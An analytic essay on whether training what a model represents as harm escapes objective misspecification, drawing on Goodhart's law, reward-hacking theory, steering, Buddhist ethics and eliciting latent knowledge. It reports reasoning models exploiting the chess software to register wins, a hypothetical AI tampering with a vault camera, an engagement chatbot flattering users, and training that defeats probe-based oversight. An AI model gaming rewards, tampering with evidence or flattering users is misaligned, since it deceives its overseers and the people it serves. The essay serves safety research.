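# Does Training What an AI Model Notices Avoid the Problem of Specifying Its Objective?

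## The problem of specifying an objective and the proposal to shape representations

The objective-specification problem in artificial intelligence is the difficulty of stating a goal so that a system that meets the stated goal also does what its developers intended. It arises whenever developers train a system by optimization, which means repeatedly adjusting the system's parameters to raise a score. A computer must be able to calculate that score, but it usually cannot calculate what the developers care about, such as how helpful an answer is or how safe a journey is. They therefore choose a measurable stand-in, called a proxy, and train the system on that.

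Since 2023, researchers have developed a family of techniques called representation engineering, which work on the numbers a language model uses internally to encode the text it processes or produces. One proposal is to use these techniques to make harm or suffering stand out strongly in those numbers, instead of scoring the model's acts. Whether that avoids the specification problem or moves it elsewhere depends on how developers choose the numbers, train on them and check the result.

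### Intent, proxy and Goodhart's law

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) write the true goal and the proxy as two functions, G and M, that each assign a number to every model training could produce. G represents how well a model meets the developer's intent, including expectations the developer would take for granted, such as truthfulness. M is an explicit formula that a computer can evaluate. They argue that the two will differ because human preferences are vague, shift with context and leave most edge cases unstated. People also disagree about what ethical behaviour is, and even one person's preferences seldom fit a single consistent utility function.

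A proxy learned from people still differs from the intended objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, developers train a reward model on human comparisons between answers. This reward model is the proxy, and it has its own errors.

A designer may know what a good objective should include but not how to weigh the parts. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to balance arrival time, comfort, traffic law and other factors. Getting the weights wrong is one of three errors in a taxonomy by Pan and colleagues (2022), which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats. In a scope error, the designer measures the right thing over too narrow a range, such as congestion on one stretch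 of road. In an ontological error, the designer measures something else that usually accompanies the thing wanted. Representation engineering is especially open to ontological errors, because a pattern inside a network that researchers have labelled "harm" may actually mark something that tends to occur near harm.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy for a goal tends to stop tracking that goal when someone optimizes the proxy hard. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. In AI, the result is usually called reward hacking, in which a system gets high reward in a way its designers did not intend.

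In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues instructed reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, to win against a chess engine. According to Maier and colleagues, once the models had inferred that the engine was too strong to beat by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the software around the game to register a win. The experimenters had asked for a win without stating the usual assumption that it should come from playing chess. Because the objective was given in a prompt rather than through a training reward, the case illustrates the gap between stated and intended objectives better than it illustrates how training affects that gap.

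A perfect M would not solve every problem either, because training never reaches the exact optimum of its objective. Networks have limited capacity, data are finite, and the search stops early. Maier and colleagues mention an image classifier that learned to associate insects with foliage and may fail when an insect appears against another background. The label was correct, but the training pictures did not separate the insect from the leaves. Researchers call this misgeneralization and treat it as a separate problem from misspecification. But a finite set of examples is itself a sort of incomplete specification, and researchers in representation engineering mostly use such sets to specify what they want.

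### What hard optimization does to a mixed reward

The effect of optimizing a flawed proxy is easy to compute in a model that Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, sets out. Let q be the true quality of an answer, and let s be a spurious feature that raters happened to reward, for instance a confident tone. The reward mixes them:

r = αq + (1−α)s

Here α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the reward that goes to quality. Before training, the model gives answer z with probability π0(z). A policy, written π, is the rule by which a system picks its outputs, and training looks for the policy with the highest average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from π0. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives log(π(z)/π0(z)) = r(z)/λ plus a constant, and therefore

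π(z) ∝ π0(z)·exp(r(z)/λ)

A small λ means a weak penalty and so hard optimization. True quality has no influence on the outcome except through r.

When α = 0.5, answer A with q = 1 and s = 0 gets a reward of 0.5, and answer B with q = 0.2 and s = 1 gets 0.6. B's reward is only 0.1 higher. If the two answers are equally likely at first, the odds of B against A become exp(0.1/λ).

| λ | Probability of B | Mean reward | Mean true quality |
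|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 50% | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 52% | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| 0.02 | over 99% | 0.60 | 0.21 |

Mean reward rises by 0.05 over the whole range, while quality falls by about two thirds. Hard optimization eventually favors the answer with the higher reward, however small the difference. A's reward exceeds B's once α is above 5/9, about 0.56, and the same hard optimization then raises quality towards 1. So a developer who cannot measure α to within a few hundredths could not predict whether optimizing harder will improve the model or ruin it.

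A weakness of the example is that the proxy ranks the two answers wrongly from the start, which anyone who looked at a few samples would notice. Gans gives an example with three answers in which the proxy looks good. Two ordinary answers, each with probability 0.49, have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6 and rewards of 0.62 and 0.48. A rare third answer, with probability 0.02, has a quality of 0.4 and a reward of 0.64. Over the original model's outputs, reward and quality correlate at about 0.88. The formula gives a mean quality of 0.74 at the start. As λ falls and optimization gets stronger, mean quality rises to about 0.86 near λ = 0.035, then drops to 0.55 at λ = 0.005 and approaches 0.4 as λ goes to zero. Moderate optimization moves probability from the mediocre answer to the good one, but further optimization moves it to the rare answer, which has the highest reward and the lowest quality.

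### When a proxy is safe to optimize

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of a proxy that can go wrong in this way. Write J₁(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns under the true reward, and J₂(π) for the average total it earns under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′). Switching from π′ to π then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The paper gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each room equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the proxy reward while lowering the value to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning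 only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

By the main theorem, on the set of all policies, and on any set with some volume in policy space, two rewards form an unhackable pair only if they rank the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy does not help, since that set has volume too. Useful unhackable proxies do exist for finite sets of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original theorem about finite sets left out: the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on one line.

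This definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A pair of policies that training would never come near counts just as much as a pair that training would reach, so hackability is, in their words, "far from a guarantee of hacking". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related point that knowing a proxy is hackable is not enough to determine whether the trained policy does well, badly or catastrophically.

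Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the test over all pairs with two conditions relative to a base policy, which is the sort of behaviour designers have in mind when they choose a proxy. A proxy must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. It is hackable if optimizing it yields less true reward than the base policy earned. In their traffic simulator, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do, but the correlation breaks down when reinforcement learning maximizes speed. By this standard, the reward in Gans's three-answer example is a hackable proxy, while the reward in his two-answer example is not a proxy.

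A further question is how hard one can safely optimize a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a suitable penalty for departing from the base policy guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty. Maier and colleagues summarize mathematical work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka from 2024 and 2025 on the gap between proxy and goal. If extreme values of the gap are rarer than extreme values of the goal, hard optimization stays useful. If they are more common, the correlation between proxy and goal among top-scoring models can fall to zero or turn negative, and more optimization then lowers the goal. Maier and colleagues consider this harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, but that is a judgement, since the proofs cover only particular families of distributions and nobody can measure the extremes of the gap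 without being able to write down the goal.

### Activations, directions, probes and steering

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers a layer produces for a piece of text are its activations. There are often several thousand of them, and we can treat them as a vector h with that many dimensions. A representation is a pattern of activations that encodes something about the model's input or output, for example that a sentence is in French or that a character in a story is in pain.

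A direction is a vector v in activation space along which a concept is more or less present. If v is a direction for harm, the dot product h·v gives a rough harm score for the text. The linear representation hypothesis is the empirical claim that single directions can represent concepts in this way. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) distinguish a weak version, that some concepts correspond to directions, from a strong version, that all do. They find much more support for the weak version. They also warn that networks seem to represent more concepts than the space has dimensions. Directions then overlap, and a change along one may disturb others.

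A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a concept in a model's activations. Given h, it might return the probability that the passage describes someone being hurt. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, though the model may not use it.

Steering means changing a model's activations along a direction while the model runs, without changing its weights. The simplest version replaces the activation h with h + c·v, where v is the direction and c sets the strength. Another version subtracts the component of h along v. Steering can also test whether a direction is labeled correctly. If adding the "honesty" vector makes the answers more honest, that is some evidence that the label is right. If adding it has no effect, the probe may have detected a feature that doesn't affect the answers.

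A developer can train a model's activations by adding a representation loss, L_rep, to the ordinary loss. The total is L = L_output + β·L_rep, where β sets how much the representation loss counts. L_rep could, for example, be large whenever the harm score is low on a harmful text. Gradient descent then adjusts the model's weights to raise the score on such texts. A developer can also use an internal score as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a policy gradient makes sampled outputs more or less likely according to their reward.

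The proposal about harm aims for salience, which is how strongly a concept is active in a model and how much it affects what the model does next. A concept can be strongly active but have little effect on behaviour. A loss on the harm score acts directly only on how active the concept is, so any effect on behaviour depends on the rest of the network.

Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, reviewed more than 130 papers and describe the methods as a pipeline, in which one identifies a representation, puts it into workable form and uses it for control. Their example, which they adapt from Zou and colleagues (2023), shows what a developer actually does:

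1. Choose a concept, in this case honesty.
2. Gather examples: prompts that instruct the model to be honest, and prompts that instruct it to lie.
3. Compute a direction, here from the difference between the activations on the two sets, or train a probe.
4. Apply an edit or a loss. In the example the developer trains a LoRA module, a small set of added weights, so that the model's activations line up better with the honesty direction.
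5. Check whether the answers have become more truthful.

If the method targets harm instead of honesty, someone has to decide whose harm counts, which texts display it, which layer to read, how large to make β, and what result would count as a failure. These decisions all affect what the model does, even though none of them sets a reward for an act.

### Four answers

There are four possible answers to whether shaping representations avoids the specification problem. Different answers may hold at different steps of the pipeline, since a developer might easily find good examples but still choose a loss that the model can satisfy in an unwanted way.

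The boldest claim is that no objective needs to be specified. On this view, only systems that maximize a stated score face the problem, and a model that perceives harm clearly can do without one, much as some moral philosophers hold that a person who sees suffering rightly needs no further rule. The theorems of Skalse and colleagues don't rule this out, because they concern reward functions, and their paper ends by recommending, as one way out, approaches that do not optimize a reward function. Steering with a fixed vector may qualify, because it doesn't search over policies for the highest score. A representation loss is much harder to defend on this ground, because it is a number that training minimizes. Even a defender of steering has to explain why perceiving harm should lead a model to avoid it, since a model could also use that perception to cause harm.

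A milder claim is that someone must still specify something, but that this is easier to get right when shaping representations. A model that has read a large share of what people have written may already have a concept of harm far richer than any rulebook, so the developer only needs to point to it. Wehner and colleagues list advantages that fit this claim: a few examples can suffice, developers can switch steering on and off, capabilities suffer little, and the effect of steering gives some evidence that the direction is the right one. In the comparisons they collected, representation engineering tended to control behaviour better than prompting or fine-tuning. They also report problems with reliability, long outputs, steering several concepts at once, and inputs unlike the examples. The last problem weighs most against the claim, because examples specify least about unfamiliar inputs, and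 hard optimization tends to lead to such inputs.

Another answer is that the same problem has moved. Laidlaw and colleagues say this about a different remedy, constrained reinforcement learning, in which developers set limits on what a system may do. They write that it can prevent misbehaviour but "simply shifts the difficulty" from the reward to the choice of constraints and weights. Shaping representations is closely parallel. In Gans's formula, let r be a probe's reading instead of a rater's score, q the property that the developer wants the probe to track, and s whatever else the examples had in common, perhaps violent vocabulary. The algebra is unchanged because it does not depend on where r comes from. Someone who holds the milder view can reply that α may be much closer to 1 for a good probe than for a human rating, which would be a real gain and one that researchers can try to measure.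 In the two-answer example, though, the difference between 0.55 and 0.57 decided the outcome, so the result depends on how the probe ranks the outputs that training can reach, and average accuracy on a test set is weak evidence about that ranking.

The most pessimistic answer is that shaping representations makes the problem worse because it undermines a way of checking the model. Suppose a developer trains a model on its outputs alone and keeps a harm probe out of training. If the outputs come to look harmless while the probe still detects harm, the developer has a warning. Once the same probe is part of the loss, training pushes its reading and the outputs to agree whether or not the underlying property has changed, so their agreement is no longer evidence of a change. How serious this is depends on which held-out measures, meaning tests of the intended property that played no part in training,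 are still trustworthy. If other probes and behavioural tests are, the developer has lost one check and may have gained a better model. If training against one probe also distorts what other probes read from the same activations, the developer has to rely more on the model's behaviour to judge it.

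## Whether seeing suffering rightly can replace an objective

The claim that a model could do without an objective is based on the view that a person who sees suffering rightly needs no rule requiring them to relieve it. Buddhist philosophers have developed this view in detail, and several recent proposals for compassionate AI draw on their work.

### Perception and attention in Buddhist ethics

Jay Garfield, a philosopher who writes on Buddhist thought, gives a short account of it in an essay for Oxford University Press, *What can we learn from Buddhist moral psychology?* He argues that people never perceive a bare object and then decide what it means to them. They see someone as a friend or an enemy and a thing as desirable or repulsive, and what they think and do follows from that. He divides the process into five parts, each with a Sanskrit name:

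1. Contact (*sparśa*): the senses meet an object.
2. Hedonic tone (*vedanā*): the object feels pleasant, unpleasant or somewhere in between.
3. Ascertainment (*saṃjñā*): the perceiver takes the object to be of some kind, such as a stranger or a rival.
4. Action selection (*chanda*): the perceiver becomes ready to act in a way that suits the kind and the tone.
5. Intention (*cetanā*): the perceiver forms an intention, perhaps before being aware of it.

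Suppose two commuters pass a man slumped on a station bench. One sees a drunk, feels faint disgust and keeps walking. The other sees a man in trouble and slows down before thinking about it. Even if they deliberate afterwards, how they saw the man has already mostly decided their response. Garfield concludes that moral training should begin with how people see, and he says that much Buddhist writing on ethics therefore puts less effort into formulating duties, rules or virtues.

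His main evidence is implicit bias, the quick association of bad traits with members of some groups. He reports that changing people's stated beliefs, or telling them about their own bias, has no real effect, while training that changes their immediate feeling towards others has an effect if they repeat it regularly. If he is right, hedonic tone matters more than information. But he summarizes a large literature briefly, and changing a quick association is not the same as changing how someone treats people.

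Buddhaghosa, a Buddhist commentator of about the fifth century, describes how such training works in the *Visuddhimagga*, a manual of practice. *An Existential Attention Norm for Affectively Biased Sentient Beings*, an article in the *Journal of the American Philosophical Association*, reconstructs his view. Buddhaghosa asks what kind of attention a person should come to have, whereas philosophers today mostly take human attention as fixed and ask where people should direct it.

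The article starts from the claim that feelings make things salient. Someone who has burnt a finger on a campfire, for example, will be watchful around flames for years. In the Buddhist account, contact with the world produces feelings, feelings produce craving, and craving draws attention to whatever feeds it. What stands out to a person therefore depends partly on their past reactions. But people also have some deliberate control over their attention, and using it repeatedly can change what they notice automatically.

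The training cultivates four attitudes: lovingkindness, compassion, sympathetic joy and equanimity. Someone practising lovingkindness, for example, looks for what is lovable in other people. This reduces annoyance, which makes it easier to see more that is lovable. The article stresses that this is a bias, because the practitioner attends to some features of a person and ignores others. Some other scholars think the training aims to remove such biases, but the article interprets it as replacing harmful biases with good ones.

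### From trained perception to an AI without a score

Garfield's essay is about people, so applying it to AI requires a further argument. Reward hacking requires a score to optimize. A person who sees a toddler step towards traffic and grabs the child is not comparing acts by a number. If an AI system responded to harm in the same way, it would have no score to game. Its developers would also not have to foresee every dangerous situation, because the system would respond to the harm in front of it. They might still need a loss function to train the system, but the trained system need not try to minimize that loss, just as people do not generally pursue the reproductive success that shaped their capacity for sympathy.

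Nobody in the literature on Buddhism and AI states the inference quite this strongly. Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) draw a cautious version of it in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*. They suggest that an AI's way of perceiving and inferring might itself reflect good principles, in place of "complex, gameable rule systems". The four principles they name are mindfulness, emptiness (holding all goals and beliefs as provisional), non-duality (not drawing a hard line between self and other) and boundless care. These are meant to shape how a system encodes its goals, without anyone having to predict what the goals should be. The systems designer Ty Sullberg comes closer to the strong version in *Engineering Compassion*. He writes that a system optimizing the letter of a rule will game it, and that compassion is "not a good to optimize toward". But he only suggests that a machine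 could see compassionately, and he calls whether such a machine is possible a huge open question.

These writers bring back a score when they explain how to build the system. For today's language models, Laukkonen and colleagues propose reinforcement learning that rewards reasoning steps which equate helping others with helping oneself, and penalizes steps that treat a situation as zero-sum. A model could earn that reward just by writing the right sentences. For later systems they favor active inference, a framework in which an agent acts and updates its beliefs to reduce the gap between what it expects and what it encounters. Sullberg uses the same framework to define suffering as, roughly, the gap between a being's goals and its situation, and care as concern to relieve it. But that gap can shrink either because the situation improves or because the being learns to want less, so a system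 that persuaded unhappy people to lower their hopes would do well by this definition.

So no one has yet worked out a design in which trained perception works without a score. That doesn't refute the inference, since steering with a fixed vector doesn't involve searching for a high score. Three objections apply even if someone finds such a design.

### A manipulator also notices suffering

A fraudster who preys on the recently widowed has to be good at noticing grief, and a torturer has to follow a victim's pain closely. Suffering is fully salient to both, because it is vivid to them and guides what they do next. A model to which harm is highly salient could therefore be very kind or very dangerous. Salience also needs a valence, meaning that suffering has to count against an act.

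Garfield answers this objection well for the human case. He argues that hedonic tone is part of perception before a person decides anything. The fraudster sees the widow as an opportunity, so he does not see her rightly. On this reading, the objection applies only to merely detecting suffering, which no Buddhist writer recommends.

However, this answer makes the developer's task harder. A direction for harm in a model's activations corresponds at best to ascertainment, the step at which the perceiver takes something to be of a certain kind. The developer also has to supply something that functions as hedonic tone and connect it to action. Buddhist training starts with people who already find some things painful and redirects their existing feelings. Human compassion does show that a mind can come to be moved by another's pain, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has built an argument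 on this. In response to a similar doubt, Laukkonen and colleagues say that a machine would not have to feel anything, because a functional analogue of the contemplative insights might be enough. That may be true, but someone would still have to specify what the analogue is and how it should affect behaviour.

Making it unpleasant to notice suffering would not be enough either. A pedestrian who finds a beggar's distress hard to bear can end the unpleasant feeling by helping or by crossing the road. Buddhist writers know this problem well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics in Indian Buddhism* lists aversion among the three "poisons" that cause suffering, along with attraction and indifference. The valence has to attach to the other person's condition, not to the observer's awareness of it. So a developer who wants a neural network to reduce harm in the world has to train it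 to do more than lower its internal reading of harm.

A well-meant act can still cause harm. In the encyclopedia's account, a man gave the Buddha a meal out of generosity, but the food was contaminated and the Buddha died. Before dying, he told his followers not to condemn the man, who had not known about the contamination and had gained merit by the gift. This is a sensible judgment of the man's character, but the developer of a medical assistant also needs to know whether its advice is safe. Right perception, as these texts describe it, mostly concerns motive, while the problem of specifying an objective also concerns what a system causes.

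### Two sufferers and one remedy

Suppose two patients are in pain and there is only one dose of painkiller. One patient's pain is severe but will pass within the hour. The other's is moderate but will last all night. A nurse who sees both clearly and cares about both still has to decide how much an hour of severe pain counts against a night of moderate pain. Seeing the suffering more vividly does not settle this. Equanimity, which extends the same concern to everyone, stops the nurse from favoring a friend, but it does not determine how to weigh the two pains.

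Some Buddhist texts do supply a weighting. Śāntideva, an Indian philosopher of about the eighth century, says in his *Training Anthology* that a bodhisattva, someone who has vowed to become a Buddha for the sake of all beings, must cause a small pain to prevent a great one and give up a small benefit for a greater one. According to the encyclopedia, this passage reads most naturally as classical utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about the best total of happiness and suffering across all beings, but scholars dispute whether Śāntideva was a utilitarian and, if he was, whether he could speak for Buddhism in general. Anyone who builds an AI on this reading has an objective again, and needs a way to measure suffering.

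Another case might not require an objective. The philosopher Candrakīrti describes a hunter whose two sons are quarrelling at the edge of a cliff. One has seized the other and is about to throw them both over. The hunter cannot reach them, so he shoots one son and saves the other. On one interpretation in the encyclopedia, he does not harm the son he kills, because that son would have died anyway. The hunter can therefore choose correctly without deciding how much one son's life counts against the other's. The case of the two patients is harder, because whichever one goes without the dose could have had it.

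A defender of the perceptual view can say that a good nurse compares the patients without a formula. Garfield is among the scholars who read Buddhist ethics as particularist, meaning that different considerations matter in different cases and no general principle covers them all. On this reading, the weighting is part of what a trained person sees, so one patient looks more in need than another. If the nurse's choices were consistent, a mathematician could assign numbers to them afterwards, but the nurse would not have been trying to maximize those numbers. This seems to be the most defensible version of the claim that a system could act well without a score.

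A drawback of a particularist reading is that nobody can look up what it implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a reading has few resources for settling conflicts between values and can leave difficult cases unclear. A hospital can accept this because it can watch a nurse work for years and ask for reasons. The developer of a new model has to compare its choices with somebody's judgements on a sample of hard cases. If the developer then trains the model on those comparisons, they act as a proxy for the objective, as in RLHF, and the model learns how to weigh values from a set of examples instead of a written formula.

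How much this matters depends on what the system is for. A chatbot asked to help torment a classmate doesn't have to weigh one person's suffering against another's, whereas a system that allocates hospital beds mainly does that.

### The near enemies of compassion

Training perception can also fail, and Buddhist writers have examined how. In chapter IX of the *Visuddhimagga*, Buddhaghosa gives each of the four attitudes a far enemy and a near enemy. The far enemy is roughly the attitude's opposite, such as cruelty for compassion. The near enemy resembles the attitude and can replace it unnoticed, such as a kind of indifference for equanimity, or a grief tied to attachment for compassion.

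Compassion and grief both begin when someone sees the helplessness of a person overwhelmed by suffering. A compassionate person is moved to relieve it, but a grieving person is too weighed down to help as well, and their distress may hold their attention more firmly than compassion would. Grief is therefore a near enemy of compassion as *An Existential Attention Norm* uses the term: the person notices the right property but attends to it in the wrong way, whereas a far enemy involves noticing the wrong property.

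This is very close to a proxy problem. A teacher might judge a student's progress by how deeply other people's pain affects him. For a callous student, this is a good measure at first, since feeling anything is an improvement. But if he keeps trying to feel more, he will eventually be cultivating grief. Similarly, in Gans's three-answer example, optimizing the reward raises quality for a while and then lowers it. A probe trained only to tell whether suffering is in view would have the same problem. It would give compassion and grief the same reading, because suffering is in view in both.

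The tradition has some advantages over AI training, though. A student of meditation does not go through millions of updates that each raise the score the teacher gives. The tradition also distinguishes compassion from grief partly by their effects, since grief gets in the way of helping, and this works like a held-out measure in AI training. Students also aren't usually trying to deceive anyone, although some have surely learned to look compassionate in front of the teacher.

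A defender could also argue that the near enemies help the approach by giving developers an old and careful list of what to guard against. Sullberg uses them this way. He names pity, sentimentality and instrumental empathy as near enemies in people, and looks for their equivalents in machines. He describes a system fixed on a single outcome, such as a chatbot trained for engagement that flatters its users, a system whose concern covers too few beings, and a system that cannot tell who is suffering. He derives three requirements from these: equanimity, non-exclusion (ruling out no class of beings in advance) and recognition.

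The match with Buddhaghosa is loose, because a chatbot that flatters people to keep them talking need not notice their suffering at all, so it is hardly a near enemy of compassion in his sense. The requirements are still useful, but they are a specification, because somebody has to decide what counts as a being, what counts as recognizing its needs, and how steady a system should remain when it cannot help. Sullberg partly accepts this. He says that compassion in its fullest sense probably cannot be specified, and that developers can only describe the aspects that distinguish it from its imitations.

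Buddhist training also takes its standard from somewhere other than perception. *An Existential Attention Norm* argues that people should cultivate attentional biases that agree with normative principles they already endorse, so the principles determine which way of seeing to aim for. According to the encyclopedia's summary, the philosopher Jake Davis takes the standard to be what people with sufficiently calm and clear minds agree on. A developer who followed Davis would have to decide who those people are before using their judgements to train or test a model.

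Rules also remain in force for most of the Buddhist path. Lay Buddhists undertake five precepts, including not to kill, steal or lie, and monks and nuns follow a much longer code. Some texts say that people who have reached the end of the path act well spontaneously. The Mahāyāna Buddhist philosopher Asaṅga allows only advanced practitioners, whose compassion is already well developed, to break ordinary rules out of compassion, by lying to save a life or even by killing a bandit who is about to commit mass murder. By analogy, a developer would have to establish that a model perceives suffering rightly before removing its other constraints. The boldest claim about AI is based on people at the end of the path, but it includes no way to tell whether a model has reached that point.

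### What an experiment with contemplative prompts tested

Laukkonen and colleagues also tested contemplative instructions on GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. They gave it 100 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of potentially harmful requests on topics such as violent crime, self-harm and hate speech, with and without the added instructions. The instructions for boundless care, for example, made the relief of suffering the model's basic criterion for interpreting rules. "Prior relaxation", a variant of emptiness, required the model to write down its possible biases before answering. GPT-4o also scored each answer for safety from 0 to 100.

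| Instructions | Mean score | Gain over the unchanged prompt |
|---|---|---|
| none | 59.4 | |
| emptiness | 64.7 | 5.2 (not statistically significant) |
| prior relaxation | 68.9 | 9.4 |
| mindfulness | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| non-duality | 71.3 | 11.8 |
| boundless care | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| all four principles | 74.7 | 15.3 |

The combined instructions improved the average answer by nearly one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread of the scores (Cohen's d = 0.96). This is a large effect by the usual conventions.

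The scoring makes it hard to tell what improved. Harmfulness carried 20% of the weight, while depth of wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance together carried 40%. If the overall score followed these weights, an average rise of about 38 points on those three criteria would account for the whole gain without any answer becoming less harmful. One of the paper's examples shows how this could happen. A student asks for help cheating on a test. GPT-4o refuses in one sentence when the prompt is unchanged, but sympathizes and suggests ways to study when given the boundless-care instructions. Neither answer helps the student cheat, but the scoring favors the longer one.

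In another example, the gain looks more like safety. A user asks for the easiest way to attack someone's moral character. The model gives some advice when the prompt is unchanged, but proposes respectful dialogue when given the combined instructions. The wording of the instructions may explain this change too. The combined prompt included instructions to be honest about uncertainty, careful about potential harms and compassionate, all of which the judge was scoring. The experiment needed a control prompt of similar length that requested these qualities without mentioning emptiness or non-duality, to separate the effect of the contemplative ideas from that of a plain request.

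A later version of the paper adds a Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. It reports an effect on cooperation with d above 7. Effects that large are extremely rare in experiments on people, but language models can behave very consistently given the same instructions, and d is large when the standard deviation is small because it is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. If cooperation rose from 50% to 70% of moves and the standard deviation between runs was 2.5 percentage points, d would be 8. The cooperation rates are more informative than d here.

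Simple instructions also change how models play this game. Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, found that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, cooperated more when prompts told it to be altruistic or cooperative than in a control condition. Results for GPT-4o may not carry over to newer models. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, cite recent work in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less in such games.

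The experiment does not test the proposal to train representations, because prompting adds text to a model's input without changing its weights. The experimenters did not measure whether suffering became more salient in GPT-4o's activations, so the model may have represented the requests differently or may only have followed instructions about what to write. They also did not optimize the model against any measure of compassion, so Goodhart's law had little chance to take effect. Laukkonen and colleagues present the experiment as a pilot and leave training for future work. A closer test would train a model's internal response to suffering and then remove the contemplative prompt. The experimenters would give the model tasks in which causing harm was the easiest way to succeed and count how often it caused harm.

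## Choosing the target representation and the examples that define it

Before developers can train or steer a model's response to suffering, they have to decide which pattern in its activations to treat as representing suffering. The milder claim, that a few examples can identify a concept the model already has, depends on this step.

### Pointing to a concept the model already has

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) explains why pointing to a concept might be easy and why it might fail. Wentworth imagines a computer model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. Because it could predict whatever they do, their values must be in it somewhere, but nobody could find those values without knowing how to read them off the molecules. Likewise, nobody could find the trees in a molecular model of a forest without knowing how to identify them from the molecules. Good prediction therefore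 doesn't guarantee that a concept is easy to find.

Neural networks have turned out better than this. Researchers have found single neurons or directions that respond to trees in networks with a variety of designs and datasets. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about a thing that matters far away from it. To someone in the next field, an oak's height and the spread of its branches matter, but the exact position of each cell doesn't. A network with limited capacity can't track every cell, so it benefits from keeping the summary, and many different networks should learn much the same one.

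Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values, but only about a 10% chance that AI would become aligned by this route in the short term. The second estimate is lower because of the later stage of training. Any data about what people want are only a proxy for it, and a system can score well on such data either by using its concept of human values or by learning how people collected the data. To favor the concept, the data must be good enough for the concept to help, yet too noisy for the system to work out the collection process. He concedes that it may be impossible to meet both conditions.

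Harm looks like an easier target than human values as a whole because it happens in the world and has wide effects. A broken leg, for example, predicts an ambulance, a plaster cast and weeks off work. But learning to predict settles what counts as harm in clear cases better than in borderline ones. A language model has to predict both a butchers' trade magazine and an animal rights leaflet, and both a judge who counts only the damage that the law recognizes and a bereaved parent who counts much more. It can do this by keeping several concepts of harm and tracking which one the writer holds. A model may therefore have a very rich understanding of harm and still leave the developer to choose among several concepts, and the examples the developer picks determine which one becomes the target.

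### Harm and what a person would call harm

Examples can also fail to distinguish a fact from people's beliefs about it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, will look good too. The AI must represent the tampering in some way to predict the video, so the developers add a reporter, a component that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on simple scenes in which people are sure of the answer.

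Two very different reporters would have the same loss in this training. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person who watched the video would conclude. They give the same answers in every training scene and differ only where a person would be fooled. If the people who label the scenes ever make a mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces the mistake.

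Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy scenes would go on answering honestly, but they want a method that works even in the worst case. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, which also published the original report, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to the predictor's internal state as a possible fix. But a human simulator can also pass this test by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that a person would consider possible.

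A search for a representation of harm could find harm itself or what a person would call harm, and these correspond to the two reporters. They coincide in nearly every example a developer would collect, because people wrote the labels. They differ when a drug interaction is harmful but no labeller knows about it, or when a false alarm is convincing. There is a particular reason to expect a language model to represent what people would call harm, since its training consists largely of predicting what people write. Researchers have since studied this problem in real activations. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) describes the aim as finding patterns that point to the truth even when a model's output is false, and reading them with a probe.

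### How examples determine a direction

The simplest way to get a direction from examples is the difference in means. A developer collects n pairs of texts, one text in each pair with the concept (x⁺) and one without it (x⁻), records the activation h for each, and averages the differences:

v = (1/n) · Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

Features that are the same on average in both sets cancel out, leaving v with every average difference between them, including differences in features the developer never thought about.

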